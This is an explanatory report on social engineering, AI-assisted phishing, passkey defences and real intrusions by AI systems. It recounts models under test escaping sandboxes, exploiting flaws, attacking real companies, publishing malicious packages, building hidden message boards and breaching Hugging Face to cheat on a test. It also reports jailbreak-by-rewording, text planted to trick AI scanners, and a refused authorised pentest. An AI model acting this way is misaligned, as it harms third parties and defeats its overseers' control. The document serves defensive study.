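An intruder can get past careful settings by tricking an employee who is allowed to change them into doing so. Security specialists call this social engineering. It often happens by email, but phone calls were the more common first step in Mandiant's 2025 cases.

### The UNC6040 calls

Salesforce sells online software that companies use to store customer records. In October 2024, a criminal group began phoning companies that use the software, according to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025). Google's researchers call the group UNC6040, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes its methods.

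The caller claimed to be from IT support and often said that the whole company had a connection problem and that the caller needed to close a support ticket. The caller then guided the employee to a page on Salesforce's real website, which companies use to connect other programs to their Salesforce account, and asked them to type in a short code. The code belonged to a program that the attackers controlled, and entering it gave that program permission to read the company's customer records.

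The program was often a modified copy of Data Loader, Salesforce's own tool for copying records in bulk. Some attackers renamed it "My Ticket Portal" to fit the story. An employee would therefore have seen a genuine web address and a plausible name. In every case Google observed, the attackers manipulated people and did not exploit any flaw in Salesforce.

The attackers stole varying amounts of data. One company noticed and cut off access after they had copied about 10% of its data. In another case, they ran small test queries first and then quickly copied entire tables. Some victims heard nothing more for months, until someone called or emailed to demand payment in bitcoin within 72 hours. Google suspects that a second group may have handled the extortion. In June 2025, the attackers also copied contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses from one of Google's own Salesforce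 accounts.

### Why a second proof often didn't help

Many companies use a texted or app-generated code as a second proof of identity at login. UNC6040's callers asked employees for the code or sent them to a fake login page that collected it along with the password. Codes that expire within a minute do not prevent this. In similar attacks in early 2026, callers used the codes on the real site while the victim was still on the phone, according to NCC-CSIRT (2026), the security team of Nigeria's telecoms regulator. They then registered their own device so they could pass later checks without the victim.

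An intruder who tricks an employee into approving a program does not need to log in. The employee has already logged in properly, and Salesforce gives the program its own token. The FBI warns that resetting the employee's password may not end this access, and that the program's activity can look like that of a trusted tool.

A group that Mandiant tracks as UNC3944 called help desks, posing as employees who needed new passwords or changes to their multi-factor authentication settings. If the help desk agrees, the second login check will accept the intruder instead of the employee.

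Calls from people posing as IT staff still work. *The call that comes from your own IT desk* (Heaton, 2026) summarizes Google's August 2026 analysis of another group, UNC6671, which calls employees on their personal phones. The caller ID can match the company's real help desk. Google found that wallets linked to the group received about $10.7 million in bitcoin from January to mid-May. In September, *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) reported that fake IT callers were taking over executives' login sessions.

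Intruders don't need AI to deceive people. A hacker stole the personal data of more than six million people from the Dutch telecoms company Odido by phoning a customer-support agent and using a fake login page. Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, reports that the police have published a reconstruction of the call with the hacker's real voice, hoping that someone will recognize it. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. AI therefore matters here only if it makes such deceptions easier or more convincing.

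### Experiments with AI-written emails and AI callers

Several research teams have tried AI-made deceptions on people. All the models they used date from 2023 to early 2025.

| Experiment | People | What counted as success | AI | Human expert | Generic bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 emails, 2024 | 112 | Clicking a link | 30–44% | 69–79% | 19–28% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2026 | 101 | Clicking a link | 54% | 54% | 12% |
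| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | Clicking a link | 10.0% | 24.2% | 3.7–4.1% |
| Figueiredo and colleagues, 2024 | 240 | Revealing a made-up secret by phone | 52% | not tested | not tested |

The first row comes from *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), in which emails written by people following a set of psychological rules clearly beat GPT-4's. The second experiment seems to show AI catching up. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited people around universities for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for information about each person, then wrote a profile and an email to match. The profiles were accurate in 88% of cases. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the request just said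 "email".

The equal click rates don't show that the AI wrote as well as the experts. The experts' email used only general facts, such as where people studied, while the AI's emails could mention a person's current projects and collaborators. The experts might have done better with the same research. Each group also had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind the 54% could plausibly be from 35% to 73%.

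Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison. They emailed the staff of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. A researcher who wrote to 100 people using the same public information as the AI drew more than twice as many clicks, but the AI's emails did much better than generic ones. The team regards 10% as a lower bound on the AI's click rate because it deliberately used small models that an attacker could run privately, and because the university had warned staff to expect phishing.

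More information about a person didn't make these models' emails more effective. People with the most material about them online clicked the least, apparently because the models wrote vaguer emails when given long profiles.

The AI's big advantage was cost. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, or about half an hour of work per click. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. A criminal can therefore give thousands of people the individual attention that was once worthwhile only for important targets.

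*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this research, cites an industry report that gives click rates of up to 54% for AI phishing operations, against about 12% for traditional ones. These are exactly the numbers from the experiment with 101 people, so the report probably repeated that result and did not confirm it by measuring real attacks.

A click alone also does not give an intruder access. Some people who click will close the page without entering a password, and none of the three email experiments measured how many would have entered one. Other researchers avoid tricking people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) has participants rate how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails look, which is easier to justify ethically but provides weaker evidence of what a busy employee would do.

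In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a phone bot by connecting a language model to programs that turn speech into text and text into speech. The bot called people who were playing employees of an invented company and tried to get them to reveal the company's secrets. It got a secret from 77% of those who had received no warning, and still got one from 33% of those who had received the strongest warning. Each success cost the researchers between $0.50 and $1.16.

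Real employees would probably be more careful than the participants, who had nothing to lose. Every participant talked to a bot, so the experiment also can't show whether a human caller would have done better. It does show that a 2024 model could hold such a conversation, and about two thirds of the participants found it realistic.

It is harder to tell how often criminals use AI voices. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports a Gartner survey in which 41% of corporate security chiefs said AI deepfakes had targeted their organization in the past year. This figure covers attacks, not successful break-ins, and people can't always tell whether a voice was artificial.

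### Do stronger models deceive better?

Some studies compare AI with human persuaders, though on harmless subjects. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had people take an online quiz while a chat partner argued for a right or wrong answer. Participants chose the answer recommended by the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68% of the time, against 60% for human persuaders who could earn a bonus. The AI was more persuasive whether it was arguing for right answers or wrong ones. This result may not carry over to break-ins, because quiz takers expect advice and lose little by following it, while an employee may know that giving out a password is against the rules.

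In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people and measured how far opinions moved. Models trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions by only about 1.6 percentage points more. Training a model specifically to persuade made a bigger difference, raising its persuasiveness by up to half. These results are about political opinions and may not apply to tricking people into revealing their passwords.

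The phishing experiments don't show whether success rates keep rising as models improve. They used different people, bait and models, so the fall from 54% to 10% doesn't mean that AI got worse. Human-written emails did better in two of the three experiments, which suggests that the models tested still had room to improve. Models from late 2026 are far more capable in other ways and may now match human-written phishing emails, but these experiments didn't test them.

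A more persuasive AI may not help much in a broad attack. Suppose an intruder emails 50 employees of the furniture retailer, and each independently has a 4% chance of clicking, about the rate for generic bait in the German study. The chance that at least one of them clicks is 87%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be over 99%, and more persuasive emails could barely raise it further. Persuasiveness would matter more against a single cautious person, such as the only administrator who can approve new programs, but none of these experiments included a target of that kind.

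### Training and timing

Companies usually respond to phishing by training their staff. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month test of this training at the University of California San Diego's health system. The researchers sent ten fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Those who clicked saw training material, or just an error page if they were in the control group. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page.

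The topic of the phishing email mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a request to update their Outlook password, but about 31% fell for a supposed change to the vacation policy. The right topic can easily outweigh the effect of training, and AI makes it easy for an attacker to try many.

Warnings worked much better in the phone experiment, where the strongest one cut disclosures by more than half. One likely reason is timing. Those participants had read the warning as part of the same exercise, whereas the hospital staff had to remember a lesson from weeks or months before. Participants may also have learned from the warning what the researchers were looking for. If timing is the reason, an adviser that warns people during the call could prevent disclosures that training can't.

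### A weaker AI at your side

Buterin proposes such an adviser in response to a larger worry that a superintelligent AI might talk people out of defending themselves. Everyone would have an AI running on their own device and working only for them. A person targeted by the superintelligent AI would then have help from an adviser only slightly less intelligent than it. Buterin suggests scams as a natural place to test the idea and points to a Taiwanese app that already checks messages on the user's phone.

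To stop a fake IT call, the adviser has to hear it as it happens. An employer can put an adviser on its call center's phone lines, which would have covered the agent at Odido. It can't easily do so on employees' personal phones, and Heaton thinks UNC6671 calls those for this reason. An adviser on a personal phone could listen if the employee had installed it and allowed it to hear calls.

Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such tools will be very difficult, and suggests that equipping politicians, civil servants, programmers and other key decision makers may be enough. That might work for the collective decisions he has in mind, but it doesn't keep intruders out, because they can start with any employee whose account gives access to something useful. At Odido, that employee was a support agent.

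The adviser also needs information. A fake request from the help desk can be word for word the same as a real one, so even a brilliant adviser can't tell them apart just by listening. It would need to check whether the help desk had opened a ticket. Anyone can make a similar check by hanging up and calling the help desk back on the number in the company directory. Neither check takes much intelligence, so an adviser with the right facts can be much less intelligent than the persuader, which helps Buterin's case.

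AI advisers have done well in tests at spotting phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, and it missed about ten. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. At that rate, an employee who gets 50 legitimate emails a day would see seven or eight false warnings and would soon stop reading them. Still, Claude did much better than the German university's commercial filter, which flagged one of 3,949 emails in Czybik and colleagues' study.

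The test emails were also not written to fool the adviser. A stronger AI could try thousands of versions on a copy of the adviser and send the one that passes. The adviser's setup is another weak point. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI agents that handle email and found that they could fail more than 97% of the time with the worst instructions from their operators. People fail roughly 9% to 20% of the time in simulations. The researchers searched for bad instructions on purpose, but an administrator could write poor ones by accident.

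Finally, the employee has to believe the adviser over the caller. A skilled caller can prepare for this by saying that the upgrade will set off a security warning and that the employee should ignore it. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment on AI warnings during a scam call, in which one group saw continuous predictions of what the scammer would say next. This can earn trust because the employee can watch the predictions come true. But the participants watched a recorded call in a conference room, so the experiment didn't test whether people would still trust the warnings when a live caller argued against them.

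### Logins that nobody can give away

Some login methods give employees no password or code that an intruder could trick them into revealing. With a passkey, the employee's phone or computer creates two matching digital keys, gives one to the website and keeps the other secret. At each login, the website sends a random number and the device signs it with the secret key. The device does this only for the web address where the employee set up the passkey, so it won't sign if a caller sends the employee to a fake page at another address. The employee can't read the secret key out over the phone, because they never see it.

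This protection doesn't depend on how convincing the caller is, so a superintelligent persuader has no advantage over an ordinary criminal at this step. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) recommends passkeys or physical security keys that work the same way. It also advises companies to stop accepting push-notification approvals and codes sent by text message, phone or email. If a company still accepts these weaker methods, a caller can ask the employee to use one of them instead.

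The table shows which of the tricks described above would still work.

| What the intruder asks for | Would a passkey stop it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Type a password and code into a fake page | Yes | Accepting logins only from company devices |
| Read a password and code aloud | Yes, if no other login method remains | The same |
| Approve a program on the real website | No | Letting only a few administrators approve programs |
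| Reset a login or register a new device | No | Calling the employee back on a known number and asking their manager |

The third row shows the method UNC6040 prefers. A passkey doesn't help against it because the employee is on the right website and has logged in correctly. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends restricting who can connect new programs, so that an ordinary employee who believes the caller still can't do what the caller asks.

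The last row is the hardest because people lose their phones and someone has to be able to help them. Mandiant advises help desks to require a live video call when risk is high, with the employee holding an official ID next to their face. AI-generated video may make this check unreliable. Calling back the number on file is more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognizing a face or voice. For the most sensitive accounts, the company can ask the employee to come in person.

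With all these measures in place, an intruder would gain little by deceiving most employees and would have to target the few who can reset logins or approve programs. This makes Buterin's fallback of equipping only key people look much more practical. Help-desk staff take these calls on company equipment, where an AI adviser can listen and look up the ticket. With a passkey, the agent at Odido would probably not have needed an adviser, because there would have been no password to type into the fake page.

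## What have AI intruders used against real systems?

AI intruders have mostly entered real systems through weak passwords, leaked credentials and services that asked for no login. They have also exploited code flaws, and the best-known case of 2026 began with one. Some intruders were criminals and spies using AI. Others were AI models that broke into real companies while their developers were testing them, although nobody had told them to attack those companies.

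### More than 600 firewalls

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices combine a firewall with a VPN login, and the Polish wind farms used them too. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes the campaign to a Russian-speaking person or small group who wanted money. Amazon's investigators did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the devices. The attacker's programs searched for management pages that were reachable from the internet and tried common passwords on them. This worked because the passwords were weak or reused and the logins required no second proof of identity.

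The firewalls were useful footholds because their settings files held staff VPN passwords in a form the attacker could recover, along with a map of the network behind each firewall. The attacker used these to log in to internal networks and, at several organizations, copied the entire Active Directory password database. In at least one case, the main administrator's password was either in the firewall's settings file or easy to guess. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before a ransomware attack.

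The attacker used at least two commercial AI services for this. One wrote most of the programs and attack plans, and the attacker consulted the other when stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker gave an AI the complete layout of a victim's network, along with working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach the remaining machines. According to AWS, so much custom software would normally indicate a well-funded team, though the programs tended to break in unusual situations.

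The attacker also tried to exploit known code flaws and mostly failed. According to the attacker's own notes, these attempts failed because the owners had patched the target, a necessary connection was closed, or the flaw didn't exist in the installed version. The notes on one victim describe its most important machines as "well-protected". When a network was hard to attack, the attacker moved on to an easier one. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when something differed from the plan.

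In this campaign, AI made password guessing and the work that follows it much faster, but it did not make an unskilled person good at exploits. That limit may already be out of date. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which Google believes an attacker developed a zero-day exploit with AI's help. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack. With a stronger model, the attacker Amazon described might also have found new flaws. Patches and closed connections would still have stopped the known exploits.

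AI tools have also made mistakes with credentials. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how spies used Anthropic's Claude to get into major technology companies and government agencies. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so the spies had to check its results. These errors probably slowed the spies down more than they protected anyone, since a single login attempt shows whether a password works.

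### Thousands of credentials in six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organization's cloud account in the second quarter of 2026 and used it to run a group of AI agents. The agents scanned other systems for weaknesses and collected credentials from them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials in under six hours* (2026) reports that they collected thousands. Even 2,000 in six hours would be five or six a minute, and SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* quotes Google as saying that the six hours included planning the campaign and building the software.

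The attacker needed only an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some text files of instructions for the agents to consult. The agents fixed errors and switched internet addresses without waiting for a person. Because they worked from the victim's cloud account, their traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses and was harder to recognize as an attack.

CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered the agents' speed and independence new, but not their techniques. Neither CyberInsider nor SiliconANGLE explains how the attacker first got into the cloud account or which weaknesses exposed the thousands of credentials. Those weaknesses could have been code flaws or bad settings, since a scan of this kind can look for both. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast AI agents can gather credentials, but weak evidence of which routes they tend to use.

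SecurityWeek attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, while the other two accounts mention only an attacker who was probably after money. TeamPCP poisoned LiteLLM, the tool through which attackers reached Mercor. SecurityWeek also credits it with Shai-Hulud, the malware that collected secrets from thousands of developers' machines.

Some malware that Google examined contains text aimed at AI code scanners. According to SiliconANGLE, the text makes extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that a scanner refuses to process the file and never reaches the malicious code below. This works only if files that the scanner refuses to process are treated as safe, so scanner makers can presumably defeat it by flagging those files as suspicious.

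Other cases also involve credentials:

- An exposed access token for GitHub let an attacker set up powerful processors at a victim's expense in April 2026.
- Google found a server running an AI-assisted program that could sort and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services.
- Mandiant investigated a malicious program called QUIETVAULT, which used an AI tool on the victim's own computer to help find tokens for GitHub and npm.

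In September, Google had not yet seen criminals run a fully automated operation that found zero-days and used them against real targets. Attackers' methods have changed quickly since then. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 30, 2026) describes recent intrusions in which attackers automated much of the work with agent software. The group's next update, on November 16, is titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

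### Claude in four misconfigured tests

AI companies test their models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information, called the flag. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for any in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude then broke into a real organization. A longer Anthropic report, published in September, adds a fourth.

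One outside company, Irregular, built all four tests. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Nobody had told Claude which systems were off limits. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In one exercise, the fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its time attacking the fictional company without success, then found and attacked the real company's web application. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also read users' chat histories and deleted an account.

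Anthropic doesn't list the weaknesses that Claude used against this company. For the three July cases as a whole, it mentions weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints, which are addresses where a program answers requests without requiring a credential. It says Claude did not find or exploit any complex vulnerability.

An unreleased research model was partway through an exercise when its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then searched for the target on the internet, scanning about 9,000 systems. It eventually got into one company's web application by reading credentials from an exposed debug page and using SQL injection, which exploits the type of code flaw found in the furniture retailer's search box.

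An intruder who scans 9,000 systems can succeed even if nearly all of them are secure. If one in a thousand had an exposed debug page, the scan would find nine.

The model stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the test from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

In another exercise, a document told the fictional company's programmers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software, but no package with that name existed. Claude Mythos 5 registered the name and uploaded a malicious package, expecting the fictional company to install it. But the upload went to the real PyPI, and 15 real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later.

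Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its own credentials while doing so, and Claude used them to get into the company's live database. Anthropic does not identify a code flaw in this attack. PyPI lets people register unused package names, and the scanner kept a working credential where an untrusted program could read it. A security tool that runs suspicious code needs especially narrow permissions.

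Ordinary sign-up checks delayed Claude much longer than any of the victims' defenses did. PyPI required an email address, and email providers required a phone number, which Claude tried and failed to pay for. Claude settled on its plan around action 70 but didn't publish the package until about action 1,400.

The fourth case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the test didn't work. It tried to stop seven more times, but also kept looking for the target and found an unrelated organization's machine that it could access. A password in a file there gave Claude administrator access. Claude then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter and read one person's personal information. Anthropic doesn't say how the model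 first got into the machine.

None of these four models tried to trick a person into giving it access. In a separate test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July, however, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The institute says no harm resulted.

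### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's test environment was harder to leave than the one Claude used. Its agents could get software only through Artifactory, a program that stores packages and controls which ones users can download. The agents had to exploit a code flaw to reach the open internet.

OpenAI began testing an unreleased research model on May 7, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that within a day, one agent got stuck on its task and found it could write files to Artifactory's shared storage. It left a note there for other agents, which added their own notes and began using the storage to trade discoveries. On May 26 the model exploited a flaw in Artifactory for the first time. The agents found several flaws, including one that let them run their own commands and another that gave them administrator rights.

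In early July the agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, found out what they had been doing, deleted the message board and patched the zero-day by July 6. Two days later, the agents set up a new message board by a different method. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that from July 8 they exploited a different flaw in Artifactory to get around its controls and reach the public internet. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

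Once they were online, the agents could use easier methods. They found credentials that users of Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models and data) and other services had left exposed on the internet, and used some of them to log in to accounts. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) counts four such accounts, each on a different service, besides the main intrusion at Hugging Face. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored files in another and only read data in the other two.

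The agents also ran programs on computers that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. Modal described the customer's code as vulnerable, but the fault it reported was a missing login, which let anyone on the internet use the machines.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two routes that AI agents used to enter the company's systems before moving laterally through them. According to the security company Rapid7, the agents compromised part of the system that processes datasets and got one of its machines to run their commands. They then collected credentials and used them to move through the internal network. Making a data-processing system run an outsider's commands usually requires a code flaw or an unsafe design, so mistakes in code probably mattered in this intrusion as well as credentials.

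The intrusion lasted five days and involved about 17,600 actions. The agents were trying to cheat on their test, since they thought Hugging Face might have the answers.

### Would flawless code have stopped them?

The table considers each intrusion separately and asks what would have happened if the victim's programs had contained no code flaws.

| Case | Known way in | Would flawless code have stopped it? |
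|---|---|---|
| FortiGate campaign | Exposed management pages, weak passwords | No |
| Six-hour credential theft | Not described for the first cloud account | Unclear |
| Exploit that criminals developed with AI | Zero-day, which Google found first | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and the real company | Basic weaknesses that Anthropic doesn't itemize | Unclear |
| Research model and the web application | Exposed debug page, SQL injection | Perhaps not, because the page would still have exposed credentials |
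| Claude Mythos 5 and the security company | Unregistered package name, credential exposed by a scanner | Probably not |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | First step not described, then a password in a file | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents leaving their test | Flaws in Artifactory | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents on four other services | Publicly exposed credentials | No |
| OpenAI's agents and Modal's customer | Service without a login | Probably not |
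| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Dataset-processing system, among other routes | Perhaps |

The models' skills don't explain this mixture very well. Anthropic's commercial scanner now uses Claude Mythos 5 to find code flaws, yet on PyPI the model relied on an unused name and a leaked credential. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws to get out of a closed environment, then logged in with other people's passwords once they could. AI agents seem to use whatever works, much as Rob Joyce said of the government hackers he led.

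If so, the mix of methods depends on the defenses as well as the intruder. An AI that faces strong passwords and closed services will presumably spend more effort on code flaws. OpenAI's newer models have already used original security research to break into a hardened test network at the UK AI Security Institute. We therefore can't infer from today's cases what proportion of AI intrusions would involve code flaws after defenders had closed the easier routes.

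The OpenAI case is the best support for Buterin's argument. If Artifactory had contained no flaws, the agents would probably have stayed inside the test environment, where they couldn't have reached the passwords exposed elsewhere. AI could have found at least some of those flaws before release, since OpenAI's agents found them later. But the test environment had one narrow connection to the outside, and a program guarded it. The furniture retailer has a website, employees who work from home and suppliers with their own accounts, so removing the flaws from one program would protect much less of it.

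Anthropic's tests had no such barrier. A setting left the internet connection open, so Claude didn't need to exploit a flaw to get out. Scanning the test software for flaws could have missed the open connection, but trying to reach an outside website before the test would have revealed it.

### How these intrusions came to light

Amazon could describe the FortiGate campaign in such detail because the attacker left attack plans and victims' files on a server that anyone could read. Google's 23,800 secrets also turned up through an exposed server. Criminals who protect their servers better are less likely to appear in such reports, and they may also be better at exploiting code flaws. The published cases could therefore make AI-assisted criminals look less capable than they are.

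Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The first two organizations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The search also missed the fourth case because the records it covered left out some of the tests with internet access. Anthropic later screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. There may still be unreported cases elsewhere, because other developers may not have searched as thoroughly and criminals don't publish their transcripts.

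OpenAI discovered the agents' earlier activity because of an outage. It realized its own test was connected to the Hugging Face intrusion only when it contacted the company about exposed credentials.

The first accounts of such incidents can also be wrong. In July Anthropic considered its three cases closer to an operational failure than to misbehavior by the models. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It also corrected a statement that the research model had entered several neighboring systems; the model had entered only one. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, is investigating all four cases.

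The list is also incomplete. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) covers an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian Medicare data portal. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Adding these cases could shift the balance between code flaws and other weaknesses in either direction.

Most of the known victims were also easy targets. The FortiGate attacker gave up on well-protected networks, and Claude's victims included one company attacked because of its name and another found by chance in a broad scan. Hugging Face is a partial exception because it is a large technology company with its own security staff. None of these intruders set out to control a power grid or an army, so the cases are weak evidence about the well-defended systems that matter most to Buterin's argument.

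The models in the tests were also easier to stop than a hostile AI would be. When Anthropic reran part of the Opus 4.7 case, the model went on to access the real company's site 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read data. A direct instruction from the operator stopped it completely, but a hostile AI would have no reason to obey the notice or the instruction.

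## Can defensive AIs find and close these weaknesses too?

A near-peer AI should find a larger share of the weaknesses outside source code than of the subtlest code flaws, because many of them are easy to check for. To find a router that still has its default password, an AI can look the password up in the manual and try it. It can also check whether a storage folder is public or whether a leaked key works. None of these checks takes the kind of reasoning that uncovered the old flaw in FFmpeg.

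Defenders can also search from the inside. An intruder has to guess which accounts the furniture retailer has, while the retailer can give its own AI the full list, with every permission and setting. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, are hopeful about this and include hardening systems among the main ways AI could help defenders.

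### How the tools work

A configuration checker compares settings with a list of rules. Checkov, for example, reads a company's cloud template files and reports whether they pass each rule. One rule might be that no storage folder may be public. The checker needs no AI and gives the same answer every time, but it can't distinguish the retailer's product photos from its order records.

Secret scanners search files for passwords and keys. The one in *Agent Audit* (2026) starts with more than 40 patterns, such as the opening characters shared by all of one company's keys. It then measures the text's randomness using Shannon entropy. If each character $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the text, the entropy per character is $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$. A row of sixteen x's scores 0, and sixteen different characters score 4. The scanner discards text with a low score, which is usually a placeholder, and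 assigns lower confidence to anything in a test or example file. A password that a person made up, such as "oaktable", may score too low and be discarded. An AI model that reads the surrounding lines could still recognize it.

Permission mappers such as BloodHound build a permission graph from a company's directory and search it for paths to the most powerful accounts. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces the idea to a 2009 paper that called such a path an "identity snowball attack". The graph also shows which single repair would close the most paths. If 300 employees' accounts can reach the administrators group, and every path runs through the stock program's service account, restricting that account closes them all.

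Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find out what an intruder could do. Specialists usually spend a week or two on a test. In an autonomous test, AI agents scan the network, pick a target, try to get in and use what they find there to go further. This can reveal that several weaknesses, each minor by itself, together let an intruder in.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

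*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested how well people and AI agents could find weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to search for about ten hours. Several AI agents did the same job, including the researchers' own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model gives tasks to up to eight other agents at once, and a separate checker tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

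The score combined how serious each weakness was with how much skill it took to find and exploit. The table shows some of the 15 results.

| Tester | Place | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
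| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 11 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The second-place finish and the $18 hourly cost in the paper's summary come from different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about what an American penetration tester earns. The $18 version still beat half of the professionals.

Many of the openings were kinds that code scanning misses. The professionals got in with default and weak passwords, as well as through outdated software and SQL injection. Eight of the ten found a web page that let anyone control a group of Windows machines without logging in. ARTEMIS reported minor problems with the same page and moved on, because it was bad at using graphical pages. It did find a weakness in an old server that all the professionals missed. Their browsers would not load the server's outdated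 page, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line.

The professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, but nobody found more than 13, and most of the weaknesses were each found by only one or two people. So a single test by a person or an AI probably misses most of a large network's weaknesses. Cheap AI testers could help a lot, since a company can run many of them and repeat the test after every change.

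The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions that they would normally have blocked, so the result is weaker evidence of how well an AI intruder would do. This limitation matters less for defense, because a company testing its own network can make the same arrangement.

Safeguards against misuse hindered some testers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refused the task and found nothing, although ARTEMIS used some of the same models without refusals. All of these models are from 2025, and AI systems have become much better at hacking since then. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) describes another prototype, which tests live company networks built on Active Directory.

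### Searching a whole cloud account

A defender needs to know about every opening, because an intruder needs only one. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) tested how completely AI agents can answer questions about a company's real Amazon cloud account. They asked 28 questions, including which roles could read the storage folders and which identities would give an intruder the widest reach.

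Claude Code and Codex had read-only credentials and could look up anything. The third system was a product of the researchers' employer, Sola Security. It builds a map of accounts, resources and permissions in advance, and its AI model searches the map.

The researchers pooled everything the three systems reported and gave more weight to findings with serious consequences. Sola's product covered 55% of the pool, Claude Code 34% and Codex 28%. The true shares are probably lower, since the pool leaves out any weakness that all three missed.

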